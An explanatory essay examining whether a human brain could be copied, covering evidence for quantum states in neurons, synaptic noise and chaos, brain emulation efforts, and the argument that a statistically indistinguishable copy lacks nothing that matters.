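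Babcock and colleagues studied how microtubules handle light by shining ultraviolet light on tryptophan, an amino acid found in tubulin, and measuring how much of the absorbed light it re-emitted. According to Echternach, the proportion was 12.4 percent for free tryptophan, 6.8 percent in separate tubulin units and 17.6 percent in assembled microtubules. The increase after assembly may be a sign of superradiance, in which many molecules share an excitation and emit light faster together than they would separately. Enhancements of a thousandfold or more in larger structures are model predictions, not measurements. Echternach says it is still unclear whether classical physics can explain the measured increase.

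In a related experiment, energy from light travelled about 6.6 nanometres along microtubules, and anaesthetics shortened the distance. Ma and Wang find this hard to explain by random hopping between molecules. Gassab and colleagues warn that a spread of possible positions is not enough to show a quantum superposition, because an excitation that is in one place or another by ordinary chance has the same spread. Even if the reported states are quantum, they last about 10⁻⁸ seconds, 100,000 times shorter than the fastest neural events.

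Wiest also cites experiments by Kerskens and Pérez, who set a brain scanner to suppress ordinary magnetic signals and found a small signal that followed the heartbeat. It faded when people fell asleep and was related to their short-term memory scores. Kerskens and Pérez concluded that the brain contains entanglement. A critic answered that blood flow, the brain's pulsation and known magnetic interactions could produce such a signal. Wiest says the critic offered no classical explanation, but Ma and Wang describe several that he proposed. They add that no independent group has published a replication.

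### Nuclear spins

The spin of an atomic nucleus could more plausibly hold a long-lived quantum state, because nuclei interact only weakly with their surroundings. The physicist Matthew Fisher proposed that the brain stores such states in Posner molecules, which are clusters of calcium and phosphate that contain six phosphorus nuclei. He predicted that the nuclear spins could stay coherent for seconds, minutes or longer. Two clusters with entangled spins might enter different neurons, release calcium at the same time and so cause both neurons to send signals together.

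If Fisher is right, the no-cloning theorem applies to part of the brain, and a copy made with new nuclear spins would lack the entanglement that links the original's neurons.

The evidence is mixed at best. Gassab and colleagues made preliminary calculations with a simplified model and found that the arrangement of the phosphates helps preserve entanglement. But Ma and Wang describe other calculations in which realistic clusters are less symmetrical and lose their entanglement in well under a second. Nobody has directly observed entangled spins in Posner molecules, either in a test tube or in an animal.

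Researchers can test Fisher's proposal by comparing isotopes of an element, which are chemically almost identical but can have different nuclear spins. In one experiment, lowering the calcium in the brains of mice deepened their anaesthesia, and injecting calcium reversed the effect. Calcium-43, which has a nuclear spin, worked no differently from calcium-40, which has none, and this result counts against the proposal.

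Isotopes of lithium and xenon have different effects on animals. Ma and Wang point out that these differences could come from ordinary chemistry or from radical pairs, which are short-lived pairs of molecules with unpaired electrons. Radical-pair reactions depend on spin, so quantum effects could change how fast some reactions in the brain run without the brain storing quantum states for long. A copyist could then reproduce the reaction rates without copying any unknown quantum state.

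There is therefore no good evidence so far that the brain uses long-lived quantum states, and physics makes it very unlikely that neurons themselves do. Such states are hardest to rule out in nuclear spins.

### Chance in channels and synapses

Even a brain without long-lived quantum states could behave unpredictably, because its smallest working parts are noisy. Ion channels are single proteins that open and close partly at random. Synapses are noisier than ion channels. When an impulse arrives, a synapse may release a packet of chemical transmitter or do nothing. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019) cites a release probability of about 50 percent for one kind of synapse in slices of brain tissue, and an estimate of about 10 percent for the same kind in a living brain. *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding*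 also ranks synaptic noise first and channel noise second among sources of noise.

Some of this noise averages out. If 1,000 synapses each have a 10 percent chance of releasing transmitter, the number that release it is typically between about 90 and 110. *Neural variability, or lack thereof* notes that isolated neurons respond very reliably when experimenters inject a varying current directly, often with a precision of less than a millisecond. Channel noise alone is therefore not enough to make most neurons erratic. Whether a random event matters depends largely on how the network responds to it.

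### What one extra impulse does

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, studied the effect of one extra impulse, or spike, in the part of the rat's brain that receives signals from the whiskers. From electrical recordings in living rats, they worked out that one extra spike in a neuron leads to about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. They also found that a single spike detectably raised the firing rate of the surrounding network.

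If each of the 28 extra spikes caused another 28, there would be 784 in the next round and about 22,000 in the one after. Actual spike counts cannot keep growing like this, partly because some neurons inhibit others, but the calculation illustrates how quickly the pattern of firing can change. London and colleagues estimate that such amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts in ways that carry no information.

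Nolte and colleagues tested how small differences grow in a simulation of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They set the random synaptic release and other noise to match laboratory measurements. They saved the full state of the simulation, resumed it twice with different random numbers, and repeated this for 40 saved states. Within 20 milliseconds, the voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as in unrelated runs. After about 400 milliseconds, the two runs showed no detectable sign of having started from the same state.

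They then made the circuit deterministic by using the same random numbers in both runs, and added a single spike to one of them. The runs still diverged, though more slowly. Even a tiny pulse of current, which at first moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds, eventually made the runs diverge. The circuit is therefore chaotic as well as noisy, so an imperfect copy would diverge from the original even if every random event were reproduced.

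In another test, Nolte and colleagues recorded the spikes that each neuron received and played them back with new random numbers, so that no neuron's responses could affect the others. The voltages still diverged quickly, but the final differences were smaller. Noise at the synapses starts the divergence, and the network then enlarges it.

### When the outcome stays the same

A change in the pattern of spikes may not affect behaviour. When Nolte and colleagues fed the simulated circuit signals recorded from a rat's moving whisker, its overall response looked almost identical across runs, and some neurons fired at nearly the same times in each. But the voltages in a restarted pair of runs drifted apart as fast as before, until the two runs were no more alike than any two responses to the same signal.

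Animal experiments also show that the cortex can be precise. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded neurons in mice using their whiskers. The number of spikes after each touch often varied as little as is mathematically possible, given that a neuron fires only whole spikes. Malyshev (2013) likewise concludes that networks can be very sensitive to small disturbances and still work with little noise.

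Chance is more likely to affect behaviour when the alternatives are finely balanced. *Many Worlds in Context* (2009) lists "certain snap decision processes in the brain" as probable examples of instabilities that magnify microscopic differences. This is plausible, but none of the experiments described here traced a random event at one synapse to a choice. Aaronson's argument that minds may be impossible to copy also requires a chain of causes from microscopic events to choices, although in his version the initial events have no definite probabilities.

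### How much of the noise is quantum

Biologists usually describe noise in channels and synapses as thermal, because it comes from the motion of warm molecules. If this motion is classical, an exact copy of the brain's state would keep matching the original as long as it was isolated, but if the motion is quantum, the copy would soon diverge.

Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, argue that thermal noise in water is quantum in origin. They treat molecules as colliding balls. Quantum theory does not allow a ball to have both an exact position and an exact momentum, so where it will strike the next ball is slightly uncertain. Each collision magnifies this uncertainty, because a small change in the point of contact causes a larger change in direction. They calculate how many collisions it takes for the uncertainty to grow as large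 as the ball's radius, at which point it is unclear which ball it will hit next.

| System | Collisions until quantum uncertainty decides what is hit |
|---|---|
| Bumper cars | 25 |
| Billiard balls | 8 |
| Water molecules at body temperature | Less than 1 |

Albrecht and Phillips extend the argument to a tossed coin. The timing of a nerve signal varies by about a millisecond, which other researchers have attributed to random changes in the number of open ion channels. Albrecht and Phillips calculate that, for a typical toss, this variation changes the coin's rotation by about half a turn, enough to decide between heads and tails. If random motion in water causes the changes in the channels, and that motion is quantum, then the result of the toss is quantum too.

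Albrecht and Phillips call this a plausibility argument, and their model of colliding balls is crude. A channel opening also looks the same in a recording whether its cause is classical or quantum, so measurements of neurons have not separated classical noise from quantum noise. If they are right, the noise has no separate classical part, because thermal noise is a form of quantum chance.

The answer matters less for copying than it might seem, because in practice nobody could make a copy that stayed in step with the original under either theory. In the same model, each collision between water molecules multiplies an error by about 4.6, and collisions happen about a trillion times a second. If the motion were classical and someone recorded every molecule's position to within a billionth of its radius, the error would reach the size of a molecule after about 14 collisions, or 16 trillionths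 of a second.

Quantum chance of this kind also does not need a long-lived quantum state. Once a channel has opened or a synapse has released its transmitter, the event has left many traces in its surroundings. Someone copying the brain could in principle record the event as well, since the no-cloning theorem does not apply to it.

A replay of a human brain would need a record of how every random event in it turned out, whereas a statistical copy needs only the probabilities. *Experimental motivation and empirical consistency in minimal no-collapse quantum mechanics* puts the number of synapses at about 10¹⁴ and the average firing rate of each neuron at several times a second. One second of replay would therefore need several hundred trillion recorded outcomes, even if synaptic release were the only source of noise.

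### How fine a record a copy needs

An engineer can calculate the pressure of a gas without knowing where each molecule is, because only averages affect the result. If the brain is similar, then below some level of detail a copy needs the right statistics but not the actual microscopic state. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) called this scale separation in *Whole Brain Emulation*. According to a summary by Shores (2009), they argued that copying a mind may not require detail down to atoms. Noise and chaos would make an emulation diverge from the original, which they accepted as long as the emulation behaved as the original might have under the same noise. This is close to the standard of a statistical copy.

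The Whole Brain Emulation roadmap considered several levels of detail, up to a full quantum description at level 11. Doug Clow, a critic whom ciphergoth (2010) quotes in *Doug Clow on the Whole Brain Emulation roadmap*, doubted that level 11 was necessary but thought a copy would have to include the shapes of important proteins. Many proteins switch between a few shapes that do different things. Prion diseases such as mad cow disease show how much shape can matter, because they begin when one kind of brain protein loses its normal shape.

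Whether a record can leave out a detail therefore depends on how long the detail lasts as well as on its size. The position of a water molecule is irrelevant a moment later, but a protein that stays in one shape for years can keep affecting a synapse. A copy can use random noise of the right kind in place of the water molecule's position, but it needs the protein's actual shape or something with the same effect.

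A copy can need to reproduce averages very accurately even when it does not need to reproduce individual events. Nolte and colleagues varied the concentration of calcium around the neurons in their model, which changes the probability that synapses release neurotransmitter. At 1.25 millimoles per litre, the circuit behaved much like living cortex. At higher concentrations, it switched abruptly to synchronised bursts and became worse at distinguishing stimuli. A copy with perfect wiring but the wrong calcium level would therefore not reproduce the original's statistical behaviour well.

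Release probabilities at individual synapses are hard to measure directly. An experimenter would need about 900 impulses to measure a release probability of 10 percent to within one percentage point, and the probability can change with recent activity. Preserved tissue fires no impulses, so anyone copying a brain from a scan of it would have to infer the probability from the synapse's structure and chemistry.

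How much detail a copy needs also depends on how neurons carry information. London and colleagues conclude that the cortex is so noisy that it probably relies mainly on firing rates. If so, small errors in spike timing would do little harm. Nolte and colleagues find that their circuit can use both rates and precise timing, depending on what it is doing, so a copy that reproduced only the rates might fail at tasks that depend on timing.

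### Brain emulation today

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed twenty years of progress and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation. According to its summary, reproduced in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, an emulation is meant to match a brain's parts and internal causes "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", which researchers still have to choose. The summary lists three requirements: recording a brain's activity, reconstructing its wiring, and building a digital model from the results.

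The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* explains that an emulation should behave as it does for the same reasons as a real brain. In this respect, emulation is a stricter aim than statistical copying, because a statistical copy need not meet that requirement.

Progress has been clearest in mapping the brain's wiring. According to a guide from the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025), researchers have reconstructed insect brains and built prototype models, whereas not even a computer model of a worm existed when the Blue Brain Project, an earlier attempt to simulate brain tissue, began. Mammal brains are much harder to map. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse brain would take twenty electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Correcting errors in the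 computer's tracing of the neurons by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

Such a map would show which neurons connect, but not the calcium levels, the state of each protein or what the neurons were doing at a given moment. Researchers do not yet know how much of this they can estimate from the structure and how much they must record separately.

Testing a finished copy would also be difficult. Nolte and colleagues could see how their circuit varied because a computer can return a simulation to a saved state repeatedly. Nobody can reset a living brain this way, so it is in a different state each time experimenters repeat a stimulus. They also cannot yet measure every signal that reaches a group of neurons in a living animal. They therefore cannot tell how much of the variation comes from chance inside the group and how much from inputs they have missed, so they could not be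 sure that a copy had the right amount of randomness, even if its behaviour looked normal.

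## The argument that a statistically indistinguishable copy lacks nothing

Even a very good copy of a brain would soon act differently from the original, because random events in the two brains would turn out differently. If the original could also have acted differently, this divergence alone does not show that the copy lacks anything. The strength of this argument depends on how closely the copy's odds match the original's.

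### Measuring the difference between two sets of odds

The total variation distance between two systems is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each outcome. Suppose a woman chooses tea with probability 0.70 and coffee with probability 0.30, while her copy's probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31. Each probability differs by 0.01, so the distance is half of 0.02, or 0.01. A distance of 0 means all the probabilities match, and a distance of 1 means no outcome is possible for both systems.

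An observer's ability to tell two systems apart depends on this distance. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the observer sees a choice by the woman or one by the copy. The observer's best strategy is to guess "woman" after tea and "copy" after coffee. This strategy is right 70 percent of the time when the woman chose and 31 percent of the time when the copy did, or 50.5 percent on average. In general, the best guess from a single choice is right with probability ½ + ½ × distance.

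The distance is also the most that the probability of any event, however complicated, can differ between the two systems. If the distance is 0.01 for everything the woman and the copy might do in the next year, their chances of emigrating differ by at most one percentage point, and so do their chances of emigrating and then coming home.

Aaronson uses this distance to define successful prediction. His predictor observes a person for a while, then gives the odds of everything the person might do later, depending on what the person goes on to see and hear. It succeeds if its odds are within a small chosen distance of the true odds, which are those that a being who knew the exact physical state of the person and the surroundings would give. Aaronson does not require a distance of zero, because physicists cannot calculate even a radioactive atom's odds of decay exactly, since they know the constants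 in the calculation only to limited precision.

A copy's odds have to be right in each situation, not just on average. Suppose the woman always drinks coffee after a bad night and tea after a good one, and half her nights are bad. A copy that tossed a fair coin would drink about as much coffee over a year, but its odds would be wrong every morning. Aaronson therefore expects a predictor to show that its probabilities do not merely reflect ignorance of something it could have measured.

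The copy's odds also have to match the woman's for whole sequences of days. If she strictly alternated between tea and coffee, and was equally likely to start with either, she could produce only two of the 1,024 possible sequences for ten days. The coin-tossing copy could produce all of them. The distance over ten days would therefore be 0.998, even though each would have a 50 percent chance of tea on any one day.

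No later processing can increase the distance. Suppose the observer learns of each choice over a bad telephone line and mishears one in ten. The 70 and 69 percent chances of tea become 66 and 65.2 percent chances of hearing "tea", so the distance falls from 0.01 to 0.008. If any processing increased the distance, the observer could apply it to the original choices and guess better than the best possible guess, which is a contradiction. The same limit applies inside a brain. If a copy differs from the original only in that its synapses release transmitter with slightly wrong odds, the distance between their behaviours cannot exceed the distance between their synaptic events.

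This is consistent with chaos, which turns tiny differences into large ones. If two deterministic systems start from slightly different exact states, the statistical distance between them is already 1, because neither has any chance of being in the other's state. Chaos makes the difference easier to see but doesn't increase the statistical distance.

### The same measure for quantum states

Trace distance, the quantum counterpart, is the largest total variation distance that any measurement can produce between two quantum states. One calculates it by subtracting one state's density matrix from the other's, finding the eigenvalues of the result, and halving the sum of their absolute values. The eigenvalues are the numbers on the diagonal when the matrix is written in a basis that makes every other entry zero.

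Subtracting the density matrix of the plus state from that of the state 0 gives a matrix with rows (½, −½) and (−½, −½). Its eigenvalues are about 0.71 and −0.71, so the trace distance is about 0.71.

| Two states to tell apart | Distance if measured at once | Trace distance | Best possible guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 and plus | 0.5 | 0.71 | 85% |
| Plus and minus | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| A random 0 or 1, and a random plus or minus | 0 | 0 | 50% |

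As with ordinary probabilities, no process that acts in the same way on two quantum states can increase the trace distance between them. If the quantum noise in a copy is within a trace distance of 0.001 of the noise in the original, and both brains process it in the same way, the probability of any given behaviour differs between them by at most 0.001.

### How small errors add up

The limit applies to a whole series of events only if the distance is measured over the whole series. Suppose the original tosses a fair coin and the copy's coin lands heads 50.1 percent of the time.

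| Tosses | Extra heads expected from the copy | Usual random scatter (one standard deviation) | Best possible guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 50.05% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 50 | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 84% |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,600 | 99.9% |

After a million tosses, the two expected totals are two standard deviations apart. To keep the distance below 0.01 for that long, the copyist would have to match the coin's probability to within about 0.00125 percentage points.

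In a brain, the number of random events is far larger. If every synapse in a copy had a release probability of 10.1 percent instead of 10 percent, an observer who saw every synaptic event would need only about 360,000 of them to reach the same two standard deviations. A human brain, with several hundred trillion such events a second, produces that many in about a billionth of a second. This observer could distinguish any copy that anyone could realistically build from the original.

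Anyone who claims that a copy is statistically indistinguishable from the original has to specify what the observer sees. Aaronson suggests the signals that leave the motor cortex, which controls movement, or the person's words and decisions. He thinks the choice among such behaviours matters little, because someone who could predict a person's hand movements in every situation could also predict their speech, by predicting how they would move their hands if asked to translate it into sign language. But a copy can match the person's behaviour well and their synaptic events poorly, because many differences in synaptic events may never affect the muscles.

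### Preparing known noise afresh

The no-cloning theorem does not stop a copyist who knows the density matrix of the noise. Suppose the physics of warm tissue implies that part of a molecule is in state 0 with 90 percent probability and state 1 with 10 percent probability, with no superposition. Its density matrix has 0.9 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The copyist can use a random number to set the copy's molecule to 0 or 1 with the same probabilities, without touching the original. The two density matrices are equal, so no measurement on the copy's molecule alone can reveal the substitution.

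The copyist can learn the density matrix from theory or by measuring many similar molecules elsewhere. Measuring those molecules may destroy their states, but it does not disturb the original brain. If some of the noise had no definite probabilities, as Aaronson thinks possible, the copyist would have no density matrix to work from.

Memory cannot be replaced in this way. Suppose past events had left a long-lived qubit in either state 0 or the plus state, and the copyist did not know which. A fresh qubit prepared in an even random mixture of the two would be at a trace distance of about 0.35 from either state, and an observer could tell it from the original 68 percent of the time. The copy would also lack the information the original held.

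Colliding water molecules store no such memory, so the copyist can place them at random. Gidney similarly suggests a looser standard, under which any state that plausible noise could produce might count as a copy.

### The argument in four steps

The case for a statistical copy has four steps:

1. If someone restarted the original from the same state, it might act differently.
2. A statistical copy differs from the original no more than such a second run would.
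3. A difference of this kind does not matter to what the process is.
4. So a statistical copy lacks nothing that matters.

This version is a reconstruction. Several authors have published parts of the argument, but apparently none has set out the whole.

The philosopher David Chalmers comes closest to this argument in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (written in 1993). He answers the objection that a digital computer cannot reproduce a brain because the brain's quantities vary continuously and chaos may amplify differences too small for the computer to represent. He finds it implausible that a mind depends on the tenth decimal place of any quantity, because biological noise would swamp such precision. He says a simulation may not do what the brain did on a given occasion, but it will do something that the brain "might have produced had background noise been a little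 different".

Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar point in their 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They begin with a strict definition of simulation, under which two systems that start in nearly the same state and receive the same inputs must keep producing nearly the same outputs. A chaotic system cannot be simulated in this sense, and even three connected neurons can be chaotic. They therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's noise. The model would then be "practically indistinguishable from a possible evolution of the original system".

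Neither version requires the copy to have the same odds as the original. Suppose the woman chose coffee only 10 percent of the time, and a copy chose it every day. She might have made any one of those choices, but the chance of her choosing coffee a hundred days in a row would be one in 10¹⁰⁰. The second step therefore needs a stronger condition, which is that the copy must be as likely as the original to behave in any given way.

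Chalmers also has the more modest aim of showing that the right computer program would have a mind, not that it would match a particular person. A program with slightly wrong probabilities might have a perfectly good mind and still be a poor copy of anyone.

### A robot with a new source of chance

Aaronson imagines an intelligent robot that gets its random numbers from decaying atomic nuclei. Someone replaces the nuclei with a pseudorandom simulation and changes nothing else. Aaronson thinks it would be perverse to say that the robot had free will before the change but not after.

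He is arguing against the idea that quantum chance makes free will possible. Physicists can predict almost perfectly what fraction of a large number of nuclei will decay in a given time, and he does not see how following such strict statistical laws could make anyone free. But the example also supports the third step of the argument for copying, because the robot seems to lose nothing important when the source changes.

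Strictly speaking, the simulation changes the robot's odds. Suppose it starts from a 256-bit seed and the robot uses 1,000 random bits. The nuclei could have supplied any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sequences, but the simulation can supply at most 2²⁵⁶. An observer with unlimited computing power could list all the simulation's sequences and check whether the robot had used one of them, so the total variation distance is almost exactly 1. No real computer could finish the list, and with a good generator no known practical test does noticeably better than guessing. The altered robot is therefore a statistical copy only for observers with limited computing power. Anyone who still feels that it lacks nothing is accepting a weaker standard than equal probabilities.

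A brain may differ from the robot in an important way. Aaronson notes that when a machine's random numbers come from a separate part, an engineer can replace that part and the machine will still run the same program. In a brain, random events happen in the same channels and synapses that process information, so it is not obvious that anyone could change the source of randomness without also changing how the person thinks.

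He imagines tiny robots that scan a brain in finer and finer detail. If some feature that matters to thinking were small enough to be quantum mechanical, recording it would change it. If the smallest feature that matters were much larger, the scan could succeed and only the noise would need replacing. There is no good evidence for long-lived quantum states in the brain, which favours the second possibility, but nobody has identified the smallest feature that matters.

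### Whether the original could have acted differently

The first step rests on physics rather than on a direct test with a brain. *Noise in Cognition* (2024) cites experiments going back to 1951 in which people's preferences between the same gambles changed over short periods. These experiments did not restart anyone from the same state, because a person who faces a gamble for the second time has new memories and may be more tired. Nolte and colleagues did restart a circuit from a saved state, but the circuit was a computer model, and they supplied the new random numbers themselves.

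In a deterministic version of quantum theory, the first step is false if "the same state" means the complete physical state. In Bohmian mechanics, for example, particles have exact positions, and these positions together with the quantum state determine everything that happens next. A person whose brain and surroundings were restored to the same complete state would do the same thing again, but a statistical copy with different particle positions might do something else.

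However, nobody could carry out such a restart, because the exact positions can't be learned or controlled well enough. Any second run an experimenter could arrange might therefore turn out differently, which is all the argument requires. Aaronson adds that one can always call a process deterministic by adding hidden variables to its state until they fix its future. He compares this to saying that every event is listed in an encyclopedia that only God can read. Bohmian mechanics is much more precise than that, but its hidden positions are just as useless to someone trying to make a copy.

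The many-worlds interpretation is deterministic in another way. Every possible outcome occurs, each in its own branch of the universe. A restarted brain would produce the same branches with the same weights as before, and so would a copy with the same density matrix. People in different branches would still see different behaviour, so the first step is true only of what any one observer sees.

The altered robot is a harder case because it would repeat itself if someone restarted it with the same seed. A copy with a new seed could do things that the restarted robot would never do. Yet few people would think the copy lacked anything important because its seed was new. If so, the argument's appeal comes mainly from the idea that it does not matter which random numbers a system gets, whether or not an earlier state fixed them, rather than from nature being random.

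That idea has an exception, because past random numbers can matter. If a server has used its generator to choose an encryption key, a copy with a different key cannot read the server's files. If a woman tossed a coin yesterday and promised a friend to act on the result, her copy needs to remember the same result. Any lasting trace of a chance event is part of the state, so a copy has to include it, and only future chance events can be left to new random numbers.

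### Whether copying errors stay within the noise

A simple calculation supports the idea that errors smaller than the noise are harmless. Suppose a copyist records a neuron's voltage to the nearest 0.1 millivolts, with an error of at most 0.05 millivolts. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 millivolts, within the range London and colleagues estimated, then acts on both the original and the copy. If the noise follows a bell curve, the total variation distance between the two voltage distributions is at most about 0.007. The best guess at which is which, based on one voltage reading, is therefore right at most about 50.3 percent of the time.

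Eliasmith, a theoretical neuroscientist, uses this kind of reasoning to argue that noise guarantees that a digital description can capture all of the brain's information processing, even though brains are not designed to be described that way. The voltages in a digital computer also vary continuously, but engineers can treat them as 0s and 1s because they design the machine so that its normal noise does not interfere.

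But the standard works only for errors that occur once. If the same 0.05-millivolt error occurred 10,000 times, with fresh noise each time, an observer who saw all the results could identify the copy about 80 percent of the time. A slightly misread voltage soon disappears in the noise, but a slightly wrong synaptic strength or calcium level affects everything that follows.

Aaronson uses a weather forecast to explain why small differences may change what happens while barely changing the odds. Suppose a computer is given the state of the atmosphere as precisely as quantum theory allows, and calculates a 23 percent chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain day next year. Adding a butterfly could change whether the storm happens but would hardly change the 23 percent, because that figure already averages over a huge number of possible histories.

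He thinks brains may be different. A small change that pushes an important neuron just over its firing threshold might greatly alter the whole pattern of brain activity, and one very bad decision can affect the rest of a life, whereas a butterfly does not usually change how often storms occur in later years. The Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap also cites evidence that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses.

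The noise at the threshold limits this effect. Suppose a neuron's voltage is exactly at its threshold, so that 3 millivolts of noise give it a 50 percent chance of firing. An error of 0.05 millivolts changes that chance to 50.7 percent. Later processing cannot increase the statistical distance between copy and original, so the error changes the odds of any later decision by at most 0.7 percentage points, even if the person's career depends on that neuron. But if a copy has small errors in billions of neurons, the total distance could be close to 1, and only experiments could show how much of it affected behaviour.

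For this reason, Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation a key assumption of brain emulation. Lasers have scale separation, since engineers can model how a beam grows without following each atom, but turbulent fluids do not. At the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants in an informal poll expected that an emulation would have to model individual neurons, and perhaps the concentrations of chemicals inside them. Two thought it might need some details of protein structure at first. Most of them therefore expected statistics to be enough below the level of neurons and their chemistry, but nobody has tested this on a whole brain.

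### Rare events and finite tests

No finite number of tests can show that a copy has exactly the same odds as the original, so a copy might pass every test it is given and still have the wrong odds for something rare. If a copy passes 1,000 independent tests without an error, an examiner can be 95 percent confident only that its true error rate is below about 0.3 percent. To rule out an error rate above one in a million with the same confidence, the examiner would need about three million tests without a failure.

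Total variation distance also gives little weight to unlikely events, however important they are. Suppose a woman would risk her life to save a stranger from a fire, but her copy would run away. If the chance that either will face such a fire is one in a million, the difference adds only 0.000001 to the distance between them. Aaronson imagines a machine that predicts most of what people do, including which socks they pick, but regularly fails to predict their life-changing decisions. He suspects that most people would not feel that such a machine had disproved their freedom.

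The copyist can partly answer this objection with a stricter definition. Aaronson's definition requires the right odds only for the inputs that the person actually receives, but he mentions a version that covers all possible inputs. Under that version, the copy that runs away fails completely, because the distance between its behavior and the woman's in a fire is 1. No examiner could test the copy in every possible situation, though, so confidence about rare situations has to come from knowing that the copy works in the same way as the original.

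Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, argues that rare events are a special problem for brains. According to research he cites, neural noise may be what the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot called "wild". In wild noise, unlike in a series of coin tosses, extreme events are far more common than a bell curve predicts, and one unusual event can affect later ones at unpredictable intervals. *Noise in Cognition* notes that psychologists commonly assume instead that noise follows a bell curve and that each disturbance is independent. A copy based on that assumption might reproduce the brain's ordinary behaviour but get its rare behaviour badly wrong.

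A computer can easily generate wild noise, however. If it picks a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and calculates 1/√*u*, the chance that the result exceeds *x* is 1/*x*². A result above 10 is then a quarter as likely as a result above 5, whereas with a bell curve an event ten standard deviations out is about 10¹⁷ times rarer than one five out. Such numbers have infinite variance, the feature that Shores finds most troubling, and a program can add long-lasting correlations too. The difficulty lies in measurement, because the copyist needs a long record of the original to find out how common the extremes are and how long their effects last.

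Shores also thinks continuous noise may be necessary, because one researcher found that artificial neural networks learned better with analogue noise than with digital noise. But a digital generator can make its steps as small as the copyist likes. Once the steps are far smaller than the other disturbances in a neuron, replacing them with continuous noise cannot noticeably change the probability of any outcome.

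In his slot machine example, a copy that always gave the same results as the original could be used to predict them, so the original would no longer be unpredictable. A casino would therefore want a copy with its own independent results, which would preserve that unpredictability. Shores worries that a person and a copy who each had their own wild noise might come to differ greatly, and that copying the noise faithfully might therefore produce a different person. But if the noise really is wild, the original's own future is just as open. The copy may become someone very unlike the person the original becomes, but so might the original if it were run a second time.

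### Equal behaviour from different workings

Two systems can have the same probability of each action but work in completely different ways. In principle, a machine could use a table that lists every possible history of inputs and responses, with the correct probabilities for the next response. If it looked up the history so far and picked a response at random using those probabilities, it would be a perfect statistical copy of a person's behaviour. Even with two possible inputs at each step, 300 steps would require more than 10⁹⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the table is impossible in practice. Still, many people would deny that such a machine had a mind, and for them it would lack something that matters.

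Sandberg and Bostrom have a definition that excludes it. They describe a system by its state *x*, a rule *f* that gives the next state from the current state and the input, and a rule *g* that gives the output:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

A simulation only has to produce the same outputs within a tolerance. An emulation must also follow the same rule *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states. The table produces the right outputs by a different rule, so it is only a simulation.

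Chalmers relies on a similar condition. In his view, a system has a mind because of its causal organisation, meaning the pattern in which its parts affect one another. A program that simulates a brain neuron by neuron has this organisation, because the circuits that represent the neurons really do affect one another in the same pattern.

If a process involves chance, each part of the copy would have to respond to the other parts with the same probabilities as in the original, even when an experimenter interferes. For example, if someone forces one neuron to fire in the original and its counterpart to fire in the copy, the probabilities of what the other neurons do next should be the same in both. A machine that only generated realistic records of neural activity would fail this test. The argument that a statistical copy lacks nothing is much more convincing if the copy must pass this test,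 but the copy then has to match the brain's internal workings closely.

### Entanglement left behind

Fresh noise lacks any entanglement that the original had with its surroundings. Trace distance measures how well an observer can tell two states apart. If a qubit in the brain was fully entangled with one outside it, the trace distance between that qubit alone and its replacement is 0. But the trace distance between the original pair and the new pair is 0.75, so an observer who can measure both qubits can identify the original 87.5 percent of the time.

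The copy will still behave as it should, because entanglement cannot carry signals. Someone could detect the missing entanglement only by comparing measurements of the copy with measurements of whatever the original was entangled with. Brains also gain and lose entanglement all the time. Light that bounces off a person's head carries entanglement away, and the person loses nothing that matters when a distant wall absorbs that light.

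Losing entanglement would matter if brains used it, as in Gidney's example of brains that recognise one another by measuring shared qubits. A copy with fresh qubits would fail that check, so it would not be statistically indistinguishable from the original when meeting a partner. No evidence suggests that real brains use entanglement this way.

Chalmers acknowledges an ordinary version of the same limit. Whether a belief counts as knowledge depends partly on the world outside the head, so copying the brain's organisation can reproduce only what the brain contributes to knowledge. A perfect copy that woke up in another city would be wrong about where it was, but so would a person who had been carried there asleep.

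### Whether the third step assumes the conclusion

The argument has a gap between its second and third steps. When someone restarts the original, the second run has the same odds as the first, but also the same atoms and history. A copy may share only the odds. Its behaviour varies no more than the original's, but this does not show that the two are alike in every way that matters. The conclusion that the copy lacks nothing assumes that only odds and organisation matter, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

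A perfectly forged banknote shows that the gap is real. It could pass every test with the same probabilities as a genuine note and still be counterfeit, because the central bank did not issue it. A web server's history, by contrast, usually does not matter, and nobody complains that a restored server runs on a different chip. The four steps do not establish whether a mind is more like the banknote or the server.

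Chalmers tries to settle the question with a thought experiment. He replaces a brain's neurons one at a time with tiny demons that play the same causal role, then gradually lets each demon take over its neighbours' work until a single demon maintains the whole organisation. He finds it implausible that the system's experiences would change or disappear along the way. In his "dancing qualia" argument, someone switches a person back and forth between a neural circuit and a replacement. If the two produced different experiences, the person's experiences would change with each switch, but the person would never notice or report it because the organisation would stay the same.

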